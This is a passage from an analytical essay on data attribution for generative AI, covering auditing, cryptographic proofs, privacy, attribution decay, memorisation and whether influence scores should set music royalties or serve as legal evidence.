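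Their protocol solves this by also estimating the error of the best possible scores, without computing those scores. The developer does part of the work and the auditor spot-checks it. The number of models the auditor must train depends only on how much excess error the auditor will tolerate, not on the size of the dataset. Reducing that tolerance to a tenth takes about 100 times as many models.

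This protocol protects the total better than it protects any one owner. Suppose a million songs each have a true score of 0.001, and each song has an even chance of being in any test subset. The excess error is then the sum of the squared mistakes in the scores. Halving every score gives an excess of 0.25, which is fairly easy to detect. Doubling the scores of 100 favoured songs gives an excess of only 0.0001, which would take the auditor on the order of 100 million training runs to detect. Retraining without those 100 songs would be a far quicker test, but the auditor would first have to suspect them. Either way, both sides must agree on the training data, the architecture and the objective, and the auditor must be able to retrain the model.

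### Cryptographic proofs

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Value*, address a case in which nobody outside may see the data. A group of hospitals sells patient records to a drug company through a marketplace, whose operator divides a payment of $1 million. If the operator quietly moved 5% of it from a small rural hospital to a large client, no one else could tell. The solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. The system works in four steps:

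1. Each hospital and the buyer publish a commitment, a digital seal that reveals nothing about their data but prevents anyone from swapping the data later.
2. They send the data to the operator, who calculates the scores.
3. The operator publishes a proof that the scores follow from the sealed data by the agreed formula.
4. Each hospital receives only its own scores, and anyone can check the proof.

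On 12 datasets, the operator's computer took seconds to minutes to produce a proof, and checking one took less than 4.6 seconds. This is fast enough for a real marketplace, and the proof would stop the operator from moving the 5%.

The speed comes from a simple formula for classification, which credits training examples according to how closely they resemble the buyer's test examples. The scores therefore don't depend on the model the buyer later trains. Scores based on gradients or retraining take much more work to prove.

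A valid proof also doesn't show whether the formula measures the right thing. In the four-song model of musical energy, a proof would certify song A's influence score of 0.4, although removing the song changes the prediction by 2. It would also certify the extra income an owner gained by sealing two copies of her data or a set of altered images.

If a developer proved how it trained the model, the manipulation by Yadav and colleagues would be harder to hide. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a training set and a model and proves that training on that set produced that model. Auditors can then request further calculations. But the survey calls training substantially harder to prove than a model's answers, because training takes a long time, often involves randomness and is far more complex. The agreed procedure would also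 have to be specific, since a developer could otherwise prove that it had followed a procedure designed to favour someone.

### The conflict with privacy

Publishing every score would let owners compare their payments and look for irregularities, but the scores can reveal private information. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) explain in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that a large or distinctive score may reveal that a person's record was in the training data, or that the record is unusual. Either disclosure could harm a patient with a rare disease.

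The usual formal protection is differential privacy. It requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results O,

P(result from D is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in O) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. In other words, changing one record must barely change what anyone sees. But a leave-one-out score measures exactly how much one record changes the model, so the better it does its job, the more it conflicts with this requirement.

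A common way to meet the requirement is to add random noise in proportion to the largest effect that any single record could have. Suppose most records score about 0.01, but a rare one could score 1. With ε = 1, the noise would typically be about 1, a hundred times the usual score, and the ranking of ordinary records would be almost random. Influence functions make this harder because the inverse Hessian can greatly amplify an unusual record's gradient. Fu and colleagues note that damping and other approximations often smooth the scores, but don't guarantee the fixed limit on a record's effect that the noise calculation needs.

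One alternative is to tell each owner only her own score. The score can then depend freely on her data, and the noise only has to protect everyone else's. But she can't compare her score with other owners' scores. ZK-Value also tells each owner only her own score and adds a proof that it is correct, but the proof doesn't limit what she could infer about others from the score.

The conflict matters less for commercially released music than for medical records. A songwriter usually wants people to know that her song was in the training set, though the developer may prefer to keep the contents secret. A music platform could therefore publish scores for whole catalogues with the owners' consent.

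Where records do need protection, Fu and colleagues find a full formal limit on each record's effect for just one approach, a nearest-neighbour method that credits a record only for test examples close to it. ZK-Value's formula is similar. The scores that are easiest to keep private and prove correct therefore measure resemblance, and a songwriter would learn little from them about what her song changed in a generator.

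## Does any single work still affect what a large generative model produces?

A music generator trained on a very large set of songs might have produced almost the same clip if one songwriter's song had been left out. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this idea on images. They found that the more images a model is trained on, the less any one of them affects a given output, which they call attribution decay.

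Researchers have studied this question in diffusion models, the most common type of image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Given the same prompt and the same starting noise, a model produces the same picture. Researchers can therefore generate a picture twice, with and without some of the training data, and compare the results.

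### Removing an image without retraining

Dai and Gifford's largest training set had 162,770 images, far too many to retrain a model without each one in turn. They instead built a diffusion ensemble, a group of diffusion models trained separately on different parts of the data, whose predictions are averaged at every step. To remove an image, they switch off every model that trained on it and generate the picture again.

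The parts have to overlap in a way that lets one image be removed without removing others. Four members are enough for six images if each image goes to a different pair of members.

| Image | Members trained on it | Members left after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| E | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| F | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

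Removing A leaves members 3 and 4, which together were trained on the other five images. The number of images an ensemble can handle grows very quickly with its size. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, mostly used ensembles of 22 members, each trained on about half the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 of the 22 members, so every image could have its own combination.

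This procedure is called ablation, and the new picture is an ablation-based counterfactual. The removal is exact in that the remaining members were never trained on the image. But it isn't the same as retraining the ensemble without the image, because it also switches off about half the members. In the table, removing A also changes the weight of F, because half the original members were trained on F and both remaining members were. The difference between the two pictures includes the effect of losing members, so a large change may not be due to the image. A very small change is still good evidence that the image mattered little.

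Repeating the procedure for every unit of training data gives a whole set of alternative pictures. A unit can be a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. If y is the original picture and yᵢ is the picture generated without unit i, then

counterfactual radius = the largest distance between y and any yᵢ

A small radius means no single removal would have changed the picture much. Dai and Gifford measured distance both pixel by pixel and with an embedding that captures what a picture shows.

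### How the radius shrinks

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothes, objects, faces and artworks. The average radius followed an inverse power law:

average radius ≈ c / nᵃ

where n is the number of training images and c and a are positive constants. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in the data divides the radius by the same factor. The fit was closer for pixel distance (R² = 0.85) than for the embedding (R² = 0.59).

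In a test on handwritten digits, Dai and Gifford found that the radius shrank as the dataset grew, even when they removed the same fraction of the data. They divided the images into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, about 1% of the data, and the radius was smaller with 8,192 training images than with 256. It also shrank when they gave every image the same number of passes in training, and when they generated pictures from text prompts, though they tried prompts only on faces.

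To check whether ablation itself caused the decay, they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on small sets of digits. Two used full sets of 256 and 1,024 images, and each of the other 1,280 left out one image. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, so ablation alone can't explain the decay.

There is less evidence about artists, because only two of the 24 ensembles used artists as units, and those two came from different collections. In the collection of 1,336 artworks, one generated picture was closest to *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's works changed the picture substantially. In the collection of 50,000 artworks, another generated picture was closest to a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works hardly changed it.

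Dai and Gifford also looked for pictures with a radius of exactly zero, which they call unattributable. In 2024 they reported finding 14 among 3,731 generated digits whose pixels could only be black or white. They tested these digits by removing 190 random groups, which works out at about 316 training images each. That is a harder test than removing one image at a time. But only about one digit in 270 passed, so the "often" in the 2026 title depends on counting pictures that changed slightly. This leaves open how small a change has to be before it no longer matters.

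### Does an unchanged picture mean that nobody is responsible?

Dai and Gifford consider a picture attributable to a unit of training data if, all else being equal, leaving that unit out would have produced a different picture. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai reasons that a piece of data did not affect the output if removing that piece leaves the output unchanged, and that if this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them.

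This reasoning fails when any one of several sources would have been enough, as with the identical catalogues whose leave-one-out scores were both zero. Suppose a music generator can learn a folk song's melody from either of two recordings, so that it loses the melody only if both are removed. By Dai and Gifford's definition, neither recording is responsible for the melody, although the generator had no other source for it. The Shapley value would divide the credit between them.

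Dai and Gifford's explanation of attribution decay makes the problem especially serious here. They conjecture that the features a model relies on are spread redundantly across a large training set, so the rest of the data can make up for any part that is removed. If they are right, attribution decay occurs exactly where their inference is unreliable, because a zero radius would show that each source is replaceable but not that none of them contributed.

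Decay could also have causes other than redundancy. Suppose the tempo model is trained on equal numbers of songs at 100 and 140 beats per minute, so it guesses 120. The table shows how far the guess falls when songs at 140 are removed.

| Songs in the training set | Remove one song at 140 | Remove all songs at 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 20 |

The effect of one song shrinks almost exactly in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset, while the effect of the group stays the same. Unlike the folk recordings, which each had an effect of zero, every song here has some effect, though it is too small for a listener to notice. The counterfactual radius can't distinguish these two cases, because it records only the largest effect of a single removal. The difference matters to anyone dividing credit, because tiny effects can add up to a nonzero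 total.

Dai and Gifford also propose guaranteeing unattributable outputs by generating pictures until one has a small enough radius. Such a filter could let through close copies of the most widely reproduced works. If a training set contained a thousand copies of a famous poster, each treated as a separate unit, removing any one of them would probably change a generated copy of the poster very little.

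The same assumption affects their test of attribution by similarity. They matched each generated picture to the most similar training image, removed that image's unit and generated the picture again. If the new picture was still closest to the removed image, they counted the original match as false. To allow for chance changes, they divided the share of matches that held after this removal by the share that held after a random unit was removed. For example, if 60% held after the matched image's unit was removed and 80% held after a random unit was removed, the false attribution rate would be 75%.

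This rate rose with the size of the training set. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* concludes that in models trained on tens of thousands of images, the nearest match is almost never the actual cause. This conclusion is too strong, because if a second copy of the image remains in the training set, the match survives and counts as false, even if the model learned the picture from both copies. The test does show that similarity is a poor guide to which image the model needed.

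### Artists, groups and everyone together

The finding means that withdrawing one artist's work from a large training set would probably make little visible difference to a typical generated picture. Her work may still have contributed to the picture, either as a small part of a common style or as one of several sources that could each have supplied the same feature.

The effect of removing several artists together is mostly unknown. Dai and Gifford named this as a limitation in 2024, and they wrote in their 2026 article that its main findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups. In the earlier work, they did remove every image of one digit or one type of clothing when they compared ablation with retraining, and the models then generated that class less often. The exception was pullovers, which seemed to become more common after retraining without them, probably because the classifier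 used to count them confused pullovers with dresses and shirts.

The effect of removing a group of works depends on the group's composition as well as its size. Removing a random 1% of a digit collection leaves plenty of examples of every digit, but removing all the sevens leaves no examples of that digit. Removing every painter who works in a rare style could change a model's output more than removing the same number of painters at random.

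The whole training set is responsible for everything the model does. As Dai points out in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), the model would not exist without any artworks. A model can need artists collectively but none of them individually, just as an election can have a clear result that no single vote decided. It remains unknown how large or how similar a group has to be before removing it makes a visible difference.

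### From ensembles to ordinary generators

Commercial image generators are not normally built as diffusion ensembles. In an ensemble of the usual design, about half the members are not trained on a given image, so averaging the members' predictions would dilute the image's effect even if the other half memorised it. An ordinary model trains all its parameters on all the data, so a single image could have a larger effect than the ensemble results suggest.

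The 1,282 retrained models help address this concern, but only for small sets of simple digits. In another comparison from the 2024 work, using 384 digits, Dai and Gifford took 1,024 generated pictures and checked whether any of the eight training images with the largest effect on each picture were also among the eight most similar to it. This was true for 272 pictures with ablation and 283 with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The two procedures therefore behaved similarly overall, but the test didn't show whether they identified the same influential images.

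Commercial models also train on far more images than the study used, up to about a billion, or roughly 6,000 times its largest set. If the power law continues that far, the average effect of one image will be tiny. There could still be exceptions, and Dai and Gifford acknowledge that a model trained on a vast dataset may generate an attributable picture.

The results may also be a poor guide to a generator that a company adapts to a small licensed collection, as Zhang and colleagues did with 22 artists' catalogues. Each catalogue is a large part of the new data, and a distinctive one may have no close substitute. The same reasoning helps explain why researchers have measured the effects of single passages on language models in short training runs with only 512 passages.

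Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) goes well beyond these experiments in suggesting that one could remove all of Picasso's work and still get an image resembling a Picasso. Dai and Gifford did not test prompts naming an artist. A model might still produce such an image, but Kaptur points out that removing a file does not remove the work, which survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. Yavuz makes a similar point about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*, whose parodies and partial copies might remain in a dataset after the original was gone. A model that could still produce something like the painting would have learned it from Hockney indirectly.

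### Memorised works

Memorisation is the clearest evidence that particular works can still affect the output of a very large model. Dai and Gifford note that image generators trained on about a billion images produce near-identical copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million.

For text, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. It gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would continue with the next 50 exactly. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Passages that it would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the *Harry Potter* book, compared with 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. On average, the model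 had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from the book collection, so an average can hide a book that the model has memorised almost entirely. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that long passages of some books can also be recovered from commercial models.

A reproduced passage is good evidence of memorisation only if the model would have been unlikely to write it anyway. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that the model never saw. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and for 1.84% of passages that were not in the data, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary predictability. Longer passages are much harder to produce by chance.

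Even a long exact copy doesn't show which file the model learned it from. The study of 200 books included Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. When tested on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 reproduced only some famous quotations in the book, including passages from the King James Bible, and it had probably learned these quotations from other sources. A model trained on the book might reproduce them just as well if its developer removed the book from the training data.

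Memorisation therefore shows that large models sometimes depend on identifiable works, but a model may still produce the same output after any single file is removed. A fairer test would remove all the near-copies of a work together. Cooper and colleagues likewise count near-duplicates as part of the training data, since the model has seen their content.

A single source can also have a measurable effect on a model without being reproduced, even if it appears only once among a large amount of other text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, added copies of a mathematics test to the web data used to train language models with up to 344 million parameters. With just one copy, the models reached a lower loss than the estimated minimum for training on uncontaminated data. However, these models were small, and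 the test is a set of problems, so it is closer to a collection of works than to a single work.

Style may depend less on any single work than verbatim recall does. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that stylistic influence is typically spread across many training passages. A language model might therefore depend heavily on one book when it recites a chapter, but on no particular book when it writes a generic detective story.

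Dai and Gifford tested only image generators, and MIT describes attribution decay in large language models as an open question. Nobody appears to have published a direct test since. If redundancy in the data causes the decay, the decay should occur in language models too, and removing duplicates should make single sources matter more. Researchers could investigate this with the benchmark from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, which can vary how often the training text repeats a piece of information. They could remove one copy of a fact, all its copies, or all the texts that might substitute for it, and see which removal changes the model's answer.

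## Should attribution scores decide what creators are paid?

Flat licence fees don't reflect how much each catalogue contributes, and they don't rise with a music generator's revenue. A royalty proportional to attribution scores would fix both problems. Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), an article from a law firm, calls for more granular payment for reasons like these, though it notes that some companies consider detailed attribution unrealistic.

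Zhang and colleagues argue that if a platform offers every creator the same terms, those who can earn the most elsewhere will refuse first. These tend to be artists with distinctive styles, whose music the platform can't replace by using more of everyone else's. If several of them leave, the platform loses more than the sum of what it would lose if each left alone.

These are good arguments against identical flat fees, but they don't make attribution scores necessary. A platform can negotiate a higher fixed fee with a distinctive artist, and a label can ask for 2% of revenue, which grows with the platform's income. Scores also let an artist's share follow what users generate from month to month, but this is an improvement only if the scores track what each catalogue contributes.

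### Why a noisy royalty costs money

In the contract model of Zhang and colleagues, the platform offers each creator a fixed fee f and a royalty rate ρ between 0 and 1:

payment = f + ρv, where v = attribution score × revenue

Creators prefer steady income, so each one values the contract at

average payment − (α/2) × variance of the payment

where α is the creator's risk aversion. Suppose an artist would accept a guaranteed $1,000 a month, v has a standard deviation of $500, and α is 2 when money is counted in thousands of dollars. At a royalty rate of 0.2, the payment has a variance of 0.2² × 0.5² = 0.01, so the artist needs an extra $10 a month on average to accept the risk. At a rate of 1, the extra is $250.

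The platform has to pay this premium but gets nothing in return, because the catalogue is worth the same to it under either contract. A platform that only maximises its expected profit therefore offers a fixed fee and no royalty, however accurate its scores are. In this model, a royalty is justified only by valuing alignment, meaning that creators earn more when they contribute more.

How well a royalty achieves this depends on what Zhang and colleagues call informativeness:

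informativeness = Cov(score, true contribution) / Var(score)

This is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the score. If it is 0.4, a score 10 points above average indicates a contribution about 4 points above average. The benchmark royalty rate is the one that maximises

ρ Cov(v, c) − (α/2) ρ² Var(v)

where c is the true contribution multiplied by revenue. The first term rewards royalties that rise and fall with the true contribution, and the second penalises risk. The model measures scores and contributions as differences from their averages and assumes that neither depends on revenue. The covariance then equals the informativeness times Var(v), and dividing everything by Var(v) leaves

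ρ × informativeness − (α/2) ρ²

This is largest when the rate ρ equals the informativeness divided by the risk aversion α, with ρ kept between 0 and 1. For example, if the informativeness is 0.4 and the risk aversion is 2, the rate is 0.2.

The formula is less objective than it looks, because choosing the unit of money also means choosing how much steady income to give up for better alignment. If the same artist's money were counted in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, α would be 0.002 and the formula would give 200, which the limit reduces to 1. Without a choice of unit, the formula shows only that, of two equally cautious creators, the one with the more informative scores should get the higher rate.

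Zhang and colleagues discuss a second possible reason for royalties in an appendix. If creators can choose how much effort to put into their music, a royalty encourages them to do more, unlike a fixed fee. In a pilot calculation with three creators, the best royalty rate for encouraging effort was about 0.98, whereas alignment alone justified at most 0.378. Royalties could therefore be better than fixed fees when a platform commissions new music for training. The effect on effort matters much less for songs recorded years ago, since no royalty can change how they were made. The calculation also assumes that the scores are right on average.

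### What the music tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested how informative current scores are, using their models adapted to 22 artists' catalogues (475 tracks in total). They scored each track's influence on the 200 generated clips with EK-FAC influence functions and with D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models, and added up the scores within each catalogue. They then compared these totals with how much the model's loss on each clip rose when the catalogue was left out of training.

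| Result | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation across artists, averaged over clips | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Ordinary correlation across artists, averaged over clips | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median change in score per unit of true effect, ignoring sign | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Catalogues whose scores moved in the wrong direction | 6 | 3 |

The rank correlations are barely above chance. The ordinary correlations are higher because they depend more on the largest effects, and Zhang and colleagues regard this as a small but real signal. Some of that signal may come from catalogue size alone. Removing a larger catalogue changed the model's loss by more variable amounts, and adding up scores for more tracks can produce larger totals. A platform could reward catalogue size without attribution by paying per track.

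The two methods' scores differ in scale by a factor of about 1,500. A factor that applies equally to every artist doesn't change how a fixed sum is divided among them. The more serious problem is that the factor varied between artists, even in sign. For 6 of the 22 catalogues under EK-FAC and 3 under D-TRAK, the scores tended to be higher on the clips that the catalogue affected less. Both methods did better than a method with no information, which would do this for about 11 catalogues. But one of the six, a classical artist's catalogue of 31 tracks and the most uniform in genre, was also the only catalogue that came close to justifying royalties under D-TRAK, so the best candidate for royalties under one method would have been among the worst under the other.

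Before setting royalty rates, the researchers corrected each creator's scores for scale. After this correction, informativeness equals the squared correlation between the creator's scores and true effects across clips:

calibrated informativeness = Cov(score, true)² / (Var(score) × Var(true))

Informativeness can also be written as S/(1 + S), where S is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the remaining error. For the median creator, S was about 0.05, which gives an informativeness of 0.048, a correlation of about 0.22 and, at a risk aversion of 2, a royalty rate of 0.024. At that risk aversion, no catalogue qualified for a royalty-based contract under either method. At a risk aversion of 1 or less, the classical catalogue qualified, but only under D-TRAK.

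Zhang and colleagues estimate that current scores achieve about 10% of the benefit that perfect attribution would bring in their model. Reaching half would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher. Even these figures are too optimistic in one respect, because squaring a correlation removes its sign. A catalogue whose scores fall as its true contribution rises can therefore look as informative as one whose scores rise with it. The platform could reverse the misleading scores, but it would first have to retrain without that catalogue to identify them.

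In another respect the test may be too harsh, because the researchers trained only one model without each catalogue, so training noise lowers the measured correlations. The loss rose in 97.6% of the 4,400 comparisons between a catalogue and a clip, which the researchers take as a sign that the measurement works. But this result may be biased, because the full model generated the clips and almost any other model might fit them slightly less well. Training a second model on all 22 catalogues with a different seed would show how much the loss rises even when no catalogue is missing.

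A second test gave similar results for a model that generates notes instead of audio. Zhang and colleagues adapted the Anticipatory Music Transformer to melodies and harmonies by 100 artists and generated 500 outputs per model. They then compared TRAK with LoGra, which computes influence functions from compressed gradients. LoGra did clearly better than TRAK, but no artist qualified for royalties under either method, and typical signal-to-noise ratios were about a tenth of what royalties would require. The two methods' scores differed in scale by a factor of about ten trillion.

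The low correlations are a good reason not to make scores the main basis of pay today. Unlike the preference for fixed fees, they don't depend on the model's assumptions about risk, alignment and effort. Attribution would probably be even harder for a generator trained on a much larger collection, because attribution decay makes each artist's effect smaller and so harder to distinguish from noise.

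Competition between platforms may not solve the problem. In the model, a creator licenses exclusively to the platform with the most informative scores, so a platform in second place earns nothing from improving its scores until it overtakes the leader, even though creators would benefit immediately. When Zhang and colleagues treated the two audio methods as rival platforms, EK-FAC won 14 of the 22 creators and D-TRAK won 8. A collecting society that serves many platforms might have a better reason to pay for research into improving the scores.

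### Why a convincing list is not enough

Creators and users will mostly see a list of songs rather than a correlation. Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues showed such a list to 26 participants in their 2026 study of the similarity tool AI-tribution. Participants approved of the display, but the researchers had staged the results, so the approval is evidence about the display's idea and design, not about whether the tool names the right songs. The sample is also too small to represent musicians or listeners in general.

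Similarity tools are especially likely to look right. According to Kim and colleagues, *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) ranks training clips by the similarity of their audio embeddings, and its rankings largely agree with human listeners' judgements. This agreement is evidence that the highly ranked clips resemble the output, but it doesn't show that they influenced it.

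*Computational Copyright* (2023) finds that perceived similarity can identify the most influential examples but misses much of what makes the data useful to the model, and concludes that similarity is ill-suited to dividing royalties. In its economic simulations, a platform can make incomes more concentrated or more equal by changing the attribution mechanism. For example, paying only the ten most similar songs for each clip would give nothing to a thousand songs that each contributed a little. Creators therefore have reason to negotiate the payment rule even if they trust the ranking.

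### Paying or crediting creators without scores

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that creators, users, publishers, platforms and AI companies negotiate what attribution should achieve in each kind of use, then test whether the resulting system achieves it. The paper notes that a blanket licence may satisfy some financial interests without detailed attribution, but a writer who wants to become known as an expert needs to be credited by name for her ideas. A fact-checking tool and a writing assistant would therefore need different rules.

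This is a sensible way to find out what a score is for, but a weaker way to get creators paid, because the parties are so unequal. Wührl and colleagues themselves say that large publishers and platforms have far greater legal resources than individuals and can change terms once leaving becomes too hard. They support collective bargaining, which would help. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes strengthening creators' position with a "learnright", an exclusive legal right to license AI training. Its holders could refuse permission unless they received a share of the revenue, though they would still have to agree on its size.

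Open Future, a European think tank, argues that individual licensing can't reach most of the content used in training and mainly serves the largest companies on both sides. In *Sharing the Value of AI training* (Open Future, 2026), it proposes collective payment instead:

1. Companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content pay a percentage of their EU revenue from that access into a single fund.
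2. In return, rightholders can no longer opt such content out of training, although content behind a paywall stays outside the scheme.
3. The larger part of the fund goes to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers.
4. A fixed share goes to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media.

Payments into the fund would grow with revenue, as royalties do, without anyone needing to know which song influenced which clip. The guaranteed share for authors also addresses a problem that better scores would not solve. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports the concern that licence fees reach rightsholders but not necessarily the people who made the works. Even a perfectly accurate score for a label's catalogue doesn't determine what the label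 passes on to a songwriter.

The drawback is that a songwriter who publishes openly could no longer refuse to let developers train on the work. Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, among others, and Mistral had called for a European content levy earlier in the year. Their interest is understandable, since the scheme would give developers legal certainty and access to training data, but the proposal is Open Future's own. It does not set the size of the shares. The collecting societies would also still have to divide the money among their members, so they might again have to decide who contributed most. They could avoid this by using records they already keep, such as how often a song is played, but popularity doesn't measure influence on a model either.

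In "Permission to Learn", published in the *Network Law Review* on 28 October, the economist Joshua Gans proposes paying creators for the harm AI causes them instead of for their contribution to it. As *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the proposal, AI companies could train on any content without asking. Once a model was in use, creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could claim their lost profits, meaning what they would have earned if the AI had never existed minus what they actually earn.

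Attribution scores don't measure a creator's lost profit, because they compare the model with one trained without the creator's work, not with a world that has no model. Suppose a composer of background music would have earned $30,000 a year without AI and now earns $22,000. Her lost profit is $8,000 whether removing her songs from the training data would change the generator a lot or not at all. Another composer's work might contribute heavily to the generator without costing him any sales, and he would receive nothing if payment were based on lost profit. People who think creators deserve a share of the value they help to create will find that unfair, but people who mainly want creators to keep working may not.

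*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that such a mechanism can lead to higher expected social welfare than either full copyright or none when negotiating over so many works is impossible. Brinsa raises the serious objection that the model assumes everyone can see each creator's harm after the launch, so nobody has to hire an expert or argue over records. The composer's income might have fallen because a client closed or tastes changed, and showing otherwise could cost more than $8,000. Gans accepts that smaller creators may struggle to collect what they are owed. The remedy would also need new legislation, so creators could lose control over training and never get the compensation.

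Other proposals are about credit. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) argue that the open web depended on creators supplying content in exchange for acknowledgement and traffic, and that this exchange has broken down. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, written for Creative Commons, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) are optimistic about restoring some of the acknowledgement. They point to systems that fetch documents when they answer. Claude, for example, can divide the fetched text into numbered pieces and attach the relevant numbers to its claims. Pleias-RAG models instead generate the supporting quotations along with the answer, so they can't fully guarantee that a quotation is exact.

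Developers could credit sources much more often than they do. Hardinges and Bejan cite a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models gave no sources. These credits are easier to check than an influence score, because a reader can open the link. But they mostly cover documents fetched for an answer, not works that only affected the model in training. They also don't reliably bring in money because, as Wührl and colleagues point out, users may be satisfied with the answer and never visit the source. Crediting sources could therefore accompany a payment scheme, but it is a poor replacement for one.

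### Who has adopted attribution for payment

Most established ways of paying for music don't use a model's gradients. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of industry practice, list blanket licences from the American societies ASCAP and BMI as fixed fees. Spotify divides royalties by stream counts, and SoundCloud divides them by what each user plays. The survey includes training licences that combine a fee with attribution-based royalties only as a proposal.

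The Swedish society STIM has gone further with its Songfox licence, which uses attribution but keeps a fallback, while SOCAN in Canada is still exploring the technology. CISAC describes STIM's revenues as auditable in real time, but tracing a payment back to a score checks the accounting, not whether the score is accurate.

The method can even differ between platforms. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that when a developer won't cooperate, Sony's attribution technology estimates the original works behind AI-generated music by comparing it with existing music. Sony's research could eventually support royalty payments, but according to the article there is a fairly big gap between the headlines and what the research paper demonstrates. If a royalty system used influence scores for developers who cooperate and similarity for the rest, a songwriter could earn different amounts from two identical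 clips. Her royalty statement should therefore name the method used to calculate each payment.

Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists existing licences, partnerships and collective schemes for AI. The number of these deals is little help in judging whether attribution scores should decide pay, because a company can license music for training and pay a flat fee. McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, considers attribution payments nonsensical from a copyright standpoint, but thinks they could still become standard practice if labels and platforms settle their disputes that way. The scores would then be an agreed convention, and nobody should present them to creators as a measurement of influence.

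Companies that claim to measure influence could publish evidence for it. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) offers one inexpensive check, which flags methods that credit nearly the same songs for every output. A scheme that relied on such a method would pay the same few artists whatever users generated. On a model that writes musical notes, ARIA's checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did. A random ordering of four methods would match one time in 24, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. A collecting society could also require retraining tests on a sample of catalogues as a condition of the licence. It could begin with fixed fees and add a royalty only for the kinds of catalogue whose scores had passed.

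## Should regulators and courts rely on attribution scores?

A record label and a platform can agree to divide royalties by attribution scores even if the scores are inaccurate. But a judge has to establish disputed facts, and a regulator has to find out whether a company obeyed a rule. How useful a score is to them depends on the fact in dispute.

| Question | Evidence that usually settles it | What an influence score can add |
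|---|---|---|
| Was the work in the training data? | Training records, a search of the training files, or an admission | Very little |
| Does an output copy the work? | Access to the work and a comparison of the two | A lead on where to look |
| How much harm or gain resulted? | Sales, licence fees and the developer's revenue | Possibly a way to divide revenue |
| Did the developer disclose what the law requires? | The published document and the developer's records | Nothing |

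### Proving that a developer used a work

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books used to train the language model Claude. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from known pirate sites. The court accepted the training as fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, but not the pirated copies. How Anthropic had obtained the books therefore mattered more than how any of them had affected the model.

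If a developer won't say what it trained a model on, a claimant can try membership inference, which looks for statistical signs that the model trained on a given work. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) lists membership inference and documentary evidence as ways to show access to a work, but warns that courts have to consider the quality of the statistical evidence.

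An influence score does not prove that a model trained on a work, because anyone with the model can calculate a score for a work it never trained on. For example, the four-song model of musical energy predicts 3 for a fifth song, outside its training set, with features (1, 1) and a target of 5. That song's gradient similarity to the query is therefore 4, twice the highest score of any song in the training set. If the developer then trained the model on all five songs, the prediction for the fifth song would rise to about 3.8 and its score would fall to about 2.4.

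A low score doesn't show that the developer left a work out of the training data. A model that has memorised a song has almost no error on it, so gradient-based methods give the song a score near zero. Membership inference often treats the same low error as a sign that the model was trained on the song. If a developer cites a low influence score as proof that it didn't use a work, the score may be low because the model memorised that work.

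### What developers have to disclose

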